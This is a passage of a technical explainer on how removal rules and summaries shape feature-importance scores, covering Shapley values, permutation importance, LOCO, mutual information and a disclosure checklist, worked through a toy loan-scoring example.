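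Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons in later layers that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel when the head is removed.

The replacement value affects compensation too. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a small model had its largest direct effect. Normalisation amplified the remaining contributions on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been helping to predict it.

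Self-repair also varies so much from token to token that no fixed correction can recover a head's direct effect from its ablation score. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relationship between that effect and the change in the logit after ablation.

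## What an importance score allows a reader to conclude

Three conclusions that readers tend to draw from importance scores can be wrong, depending largely on the removal rule. These are that the model ignores a feature with a score of zero, that changing a feature with a large score would change the output, and that a feature with a large score carries information about the outcome. The examples below use Shapley values of the prediction unless otherwise noted.

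### Zero scores

Under any removal rule, a feature can score zero even though the model uses it. With a fixed baseline of (1,1), the applicant's income scored zero, although the lender's formula, 10 × x1, uses only income. With marginal removal, any feature at its mean scores zero in a linear model. The same is true of conditional and causal removal when features are independent and don't influence one another, because all three rules then give the same scores. Averaging absolute scores over many cases removes this problem in a linear model, because a feature that varies can't be at its mean in every case.

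Zeros can also come from cancellation. An example is f = −2·x1 + 3·x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For the case (1,1), conditional removal gives v(none) = 0, v(1) = 0.4, v(2) = 1.4 and v(1,2) = 1.

score of feature 1 = ½ (0.4 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1.4) = 0

Feature 1 raises the prediction when it is added first, because it predicts a high x2, and lowers the prediction by the same amount when it is added second. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that contributions can also cancel under causal removal.

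Retraining can give a feature a score of zero because it never runs the original formula. If profit has nothing to do with income or home ownership, every retrained model predicts the same average, so income scores zero however much the lender relies on it.

If a feature is removed with a fixed baseline or by marginal removal, a nonzero score means that the model responds to that feature, although perhaps only at inputs that never appear in the data. Under conditional removal or retraining, a feature that the model ignores can also get a nonzero score, as home ownership did with its score of 1.5.

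### Large scores and changes in the output

Suppose a lender's formula outputs 10 for every applicant who has a high income, owns a home, or both, and 0 for everyone else. For the applicant (1,1), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 10, yet each feature has an importance of 5 with a baseline of (0,0). In the loan data, 60% of applicants get a 10, so v(none) is 6 under marginal, conditional and causal removal. Keeping either feature raises v to 10, so each feature has an importance of 2. A perfect surrogate also gives each feature 2, and so does retraining if the formula matches the true profit.

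Leave-one-out scores are zero here, and they suit the question better. With a fixed baseline, a feature's leave-one-out score is the change in output when only that feature is set to its baseline value.

Even when changing a feature changes the output, the feature's score may not equal the size of the change. Under the formula 10 × x1, income scores 5 with marginal removal because this method compares the applicant with the average applicant, but switching the applicant's income to 0 lowers the loan score by 10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that some published applied papers wrongly assume that a one-unit increase in a feature changes the prediction by the feature's score. A change in someone's real circumstances can also alter other features, and only causal removal accounts for this.

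### Large scores and the outcome

When v is the prediction, the true outcome affects the score only if the removal rule trains models on it. Suppose again that profit is unrelated to both features. Income still scores 10 with a baseline of (0,0), 5 with marginal removal, and 3.5 with conditional removal or a surrogate. Causal removal gives 5 or 3.5, depending on how the features affect each other, and only retraining gives zero.

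Retraining comes closest to supporting this reading, but a feature may be informative only in combination with others. One example is the earlier rule, which gives 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. If the true outcome follows this rule, retraining also gives each feature a score of ¼ when the outcome is 1, although neither feature is informative by itself.

### When v measures information

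Using the loss instead of the prediction brings the outcome into v, and under two conditions the result has an exact meaning. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict another. For a label Y and the kept features X_S, it is

I(Y; X_S) = E[log (P(Y given X_S) / P(Y))]

It is zero when the two are independent and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Covert and colleagues show that v(S) equals this quantity plus a constant if the method uses conditional removal, the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy. The derivation is short:

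1. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The dataset-level value function is therefore v(S) = E[log F(Y; X_S)], where F(Y; X_S) is the partial prediction's probability for the true label.
2. An optimal model outputs P(Y given X). Averaging this over the removed features, given the kept ones, yields P(Y given X_S).
3. Hence v(S) = E[log P(Y given X_S)] = I(Y; X_S) + E[log P(Y)]. The last term doesn't depend on S.

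Suppose applicants repay exactly when they have a high income. Income then carries 1 bit about repayment and home ownership carries 0.28 bits. Together they carry 1 bit, so the Shapley values are 0.86 for income and 0.14 for home ownership. The leave-one-out scores, which measure the information each feature adds to the other, are 0.72 for income and 0 for home ownership.

Adding a feature never reduces mutual information, so contributions can't cancel, and a Shapley value of zero means the feature adds nothing to any set. For a single case, the corresponding quantity can be negative. If an applicant has a high income and no home, knowing only that they have no home lowers the probability of repayment from 0.5 to 0.2, a contribution of log(0.2/0.5) = −1.3 bits.

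If either condition fails, v(S) loses a further amount:

v(S) = I(Y; X_S) + E[log P(Y)] − E[log (P(Y given X_S) / F(Y; X_S))]

The last expectation is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the partial predictions are from the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it can differ from set to set. With marginal removal, keeping only home ownership gives a repayment probability of 0.5 for everyone, when the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. This error adds 0.28 bits of loss, which cancels all the information in home ownership.

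If the model is inaccurate, keeping an informative feature can lower v, even with conditional removal. Suppose the model gives high-income applicants a 0.9 probability of repaying and the others 0.1, but the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Income carries a little information about repayment, but keeping it lowers v from −1 to −1.42 bits.

Covert and colleagues also describe a version that still requires conditional removal but not an optimal model. It replaces the true label with a label drawn from the model's probabilities, so v(S) measures information about the model's output.

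### Copies and groups

The summary can matter as much as the removal rule. Suppose income and home ownership always coincide, half of the applicants have both, and the lender uses f = 5·x1 + 5·x2. For an applicant with both, v(none) is 5 and v(1,2) is 10. If only one feature is kept, v is 10 under conditional removal, because the kept feature determines the other, and 7.5 under marginal removal.

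| Removal rule | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Conditional | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A conditional leave-one-out score of zero for each feature means only that the feature isn't needed while the other remains. Someone who drops every feature with a score of zero would drop both, and the prediction would fall back to 5.

Removing correlated features as a group avoids this error. The group's score is

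v(D) − v(D without the group)

which is 10 − 5 = 5 here under either rule. For a dataset-level score based on retraining, the analyst applies the leave-one-covariate-out procedure to all the group's columns at once. A Shapley calculation can also treat the group as a single feature. A group score doesn't divide the credit among its members, and someone has to choose the groups, for instance from a correlation matrix or from knowledge of what the columns measure.

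Groups are especially useful when features are shares of a fixed total, such as the percentages of a household's spending on housing, food and everything else. Each share can be calculated from the others, so no single share adds information. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) shows that tests for added information can't find relevant features in such data. Analysts commonly drop one column to get around this, but if that column is the one that matters, they can no longer find it, and all the remaining columns can appear relevant because together they determine its value.

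### Three global tests

Scientists often use dataset-level scores to test whether a feature is related to an outcome. Such a test needs a null hypothesis that states precisely what "unrelated" means. The marginal null hypothesis is that the feature and the outcome are independent. The conditional null hypothesis is that the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known.

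If profit is 10 × x1 and the lender's model is perfect, three common measures based on squared error give these scores:

| Measure | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 32 | 0 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | 16 | 0 |

A shuffled income differs from the real one for half of the applicants, and each difference adds 10² = 100 to that applicant's squared error. Drawing income conditionally on home ownership reduces that share to 32%, so the conditional permutation score is 32, exactly twice the LOCO score of 16. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that this ratio always holds for squared error and the best possible models. It holds because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw.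 *LUCID* (2026) defines LOCO as the loss between the reduced model's predictions and the full model's, rather than as an increase in error, but under the same conditions this also gives 16.

A nonzero score supports the strongest conclusion when it comes from conditional permutation. If a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, replacing it with a draw that fits those features doesn't change the joint distribution of features and outcome, so any model's loss stays the same. A nonzero score therefore disproves the conditional null hypothesis, even if the model is poor. LOCO gives this guarantee only when both of its models are optimal.

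Researchers disagree about which null hypothesis permutation importance suits. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* associates it with the marginal one, but only under strong assumptions about independence, and considers it unsuitable for the conditional one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue the opposite, that it suits the conditional hypothesis when the model is optimal. An optimal model's predictions don't depend on a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature has no effect. The loan table supports their view, since home ownership scores zero although it is clearly associated with profit.

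Their argument requires that no feature is an exact function of the others. The *Guide* shows what can happen when one is. Suppose x1 and x2 are copies of each other with variance 1, and both are unrelated to the outcome, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The model x1 − x2 always outputs 0 on real data, which is the best possible prediction, but shuffling x1 raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

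Near-copies can cause the same problem in practice. In one simulation in the *Guide*, a linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 rows, explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. The model included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, where x1 and x2 were near-copies unrelated to the outcome, and permutation importance marked both as relevant. A model can therefore be highly accurate on real rows and still be too far from the optimum for the theoretical result to apply.

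Conditional permutation also tolerates some estimation error. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that the method can identify an irrelevant feature if either the outcome model or the model of that feature given the others is accurate. But when the true score is zero, the usual large-sample formula for a confidence interval is not valid for this measure or for LOCO.

No single score can test both null hypotheses. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for these measures, warns that each one quantifies how much a model relies on a feature under one way of disturbing the feature, and isn't a general measure of statistical dependence.

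### Five kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues extend this approach beyond the two statistical hypotheses. They propose that analysts first define what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, then choose a method that gives a score of zero only when a feature is irrelevant in that sense. The table applies their five definitions of irrelevance to home ownership when profit is 10 × x1 and the model uses the same formula.

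| Kind | A feature is irrelevant if | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never depends on it | Irrelevant |
| Marginal | The outcome is independent of it | Relevant |
| Conditional | It adds no information to the other features | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | The best model of a chosen type does equally well without it | Irrelevant, for flexible models |
| Causal | Setting it in the world doesn't change the outcome | Depends on whether ownership affects income |

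They prove that some of these definitions coincide under certain conditions. Marginal and causal irrelevance are the same when an experimenter assigns the feature at random. Risk-based and conditional irrelevance are the same if the model type can represent the true probabilities and the expected loss is lowest only when the model predicts them exactly. Functional and conditional irrelevance are the same if the features fully determine the outcome, none is redundant and the function is sufficiently regular.

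Outside these conditions, a feature can be relevant under one definition and irrelevant under another. If x2 = x1² and the outcome is x2, then x2 is conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information once x1 is known. It is still relevant to the best linear model, which can't square x1. Similarly, if a drug acts only through blood pressure, knowing whether a patient took it adds no information about the outcome once blood pressure is known, yet giving it to patients changes their outcomes.

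Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind a reader can infer from a score of zero. LOCO, computed with the best models of the chosen type, is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense. Shapley values of the loss don't have this property. In a chain where x1 affects x2, x2 affects x3 and x3 affects the outcome, x1 adds nothing once x3 is known, but it still gets credit in sets without x2 and x3.

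One study compared methods on ten simulated mechanisms, each with 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. When the outcome depended on pairs of near-copies, permutation importance assigned importance to both members of a pair. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) assigned so little to either that they were hard to tell from the noise features. Methods also disagreed on real measurements from 461 breast tumours, where a random forest predicted the tumour type from 300 molecular features. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, while knockoffs, which test conditional relevance by comparing features with synthetic stand-ins, did not detect it. The correct importance scores for the tumour data are unknown, so only the simulations show that methods can disagree because they define importance differently, rather than because of estimation error.

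### What d scores can't reproduce

Readers may also want to use scores to predict what happens when features are missing. An additive explanation gives a constant and one score per feature, and predicts v(S) by adding the scores of the kept features to the constant. With ten features, it uses 11 numbers to estimate 1,024 partial predictions.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, state the limit exactly. They treat both the model and its explanation as functions of which features are kept. An explanation algorithm receives the model and a set S of kept features, and returns a function g from a class G of interpretable functions, such as additive ones. The algorithm is consistent if it returns the same g for every S. An explanation is efficient at S if g(S) equals the model's output for S. For Shapley values, efficiency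 at the full set is the property described earlier.

They prove that if G is a strict subset of the class of models, then for any explanation algorithm there is at least one model for which the algorithm either isn't consistent or isn't efficient at some S. This is because a single g in G that matched a model at every S would be identical to that model, so no such g exists for a model outside G.

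The lender's formula 10 × x1 shows how the removal rule affects this limit. With marginal removal, the partial predictions are 5, 10, 5 and 10, and the constant 5 with scores of 5 and 0 reproduces all of them. Conditional removal adds the redundant interaction described earlier, so no additive explanation can match every value:

| Kept features | v, conditional | Constant plus Shapley values | Best single additive fit |
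|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Income | 10 | 8.5 | 9.25 |
| Home ownership | 8 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10.75 |

The Shapley values are exact when all features are kept or all are removed, and wrong by 1.5 when only some are kept. Recomputing the scores with only income kept would give income 5 instead of 3.5, which is the inconsistency in the theorem. The best single set of scores, by least squares, is wrong by 0.75 in every case.

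Zhang and colleagues also prove a quantitative version for several explanations that each cover a different part of the possible sets. Each explanation has two distances on its own part: one from the model and one from the average of all the explanations. The sum of these distances across all the explanations is at least the error of the best single explanation. Giving each part its own explanation can therefore reduce the error only by making the explanations differ, unless the model is already close to an interpretable one.

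Adding terms for pairs or larger groups of features relaxes the limit. In a test with a function of three features that contained pairwise terms, ordinary SHAP scores matched the function for only one of the eight combinations of features, the full input. Shapley Taylor and Faith-SHAP, two extensions of the Shapley value with pairwise terms, matched all eight. But the number of terms grows quickly, and a longer explanation is harder to read.

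### What a report has to disclose

A score can support a conclusion only if the reader knows how the analyst produced it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which they do not present as an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to the loan applicant's conditional Shapley values of 3.5 and 1.5.

| Item | Disclosure for the loan applicant |
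|---|---|
| Model and output | f = 10 × x1; the loan score for (1,1) |
| Features and display | Income and home ownership, coded 0 or 1; signed scores |
| Baseline or reference data | All applicants, in the proportions of the loan table |
| Value function | Average loan score among applicants who share the kept values |
| Choice of sets | All four sets |
| Axioms | Scores add up to 10 − 5; an unused feature can get credit |
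| Approximation | None; otherwise sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty |
| Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the model or its training labels are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one test result for each |
| Known failure modes | The features have a correlation of 0.6, so credit moves between them |

The entries for the reference data and the value function define what "absent" means. Without them, a reader can't tell whether home ownership's score of 1.5 comes from the formula or from the link between owning a home and having a high income. A report of a faithfulness test's result should also include the removal rule that the test itself used.

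The checklist covers explanations of single predictions. For a dataset-level score, the report must also state the loss function, the null hypothesis the score is meant to test, and whether the analyst retrained the model. If the analyst removed features in groups, the report should list the members of each group.
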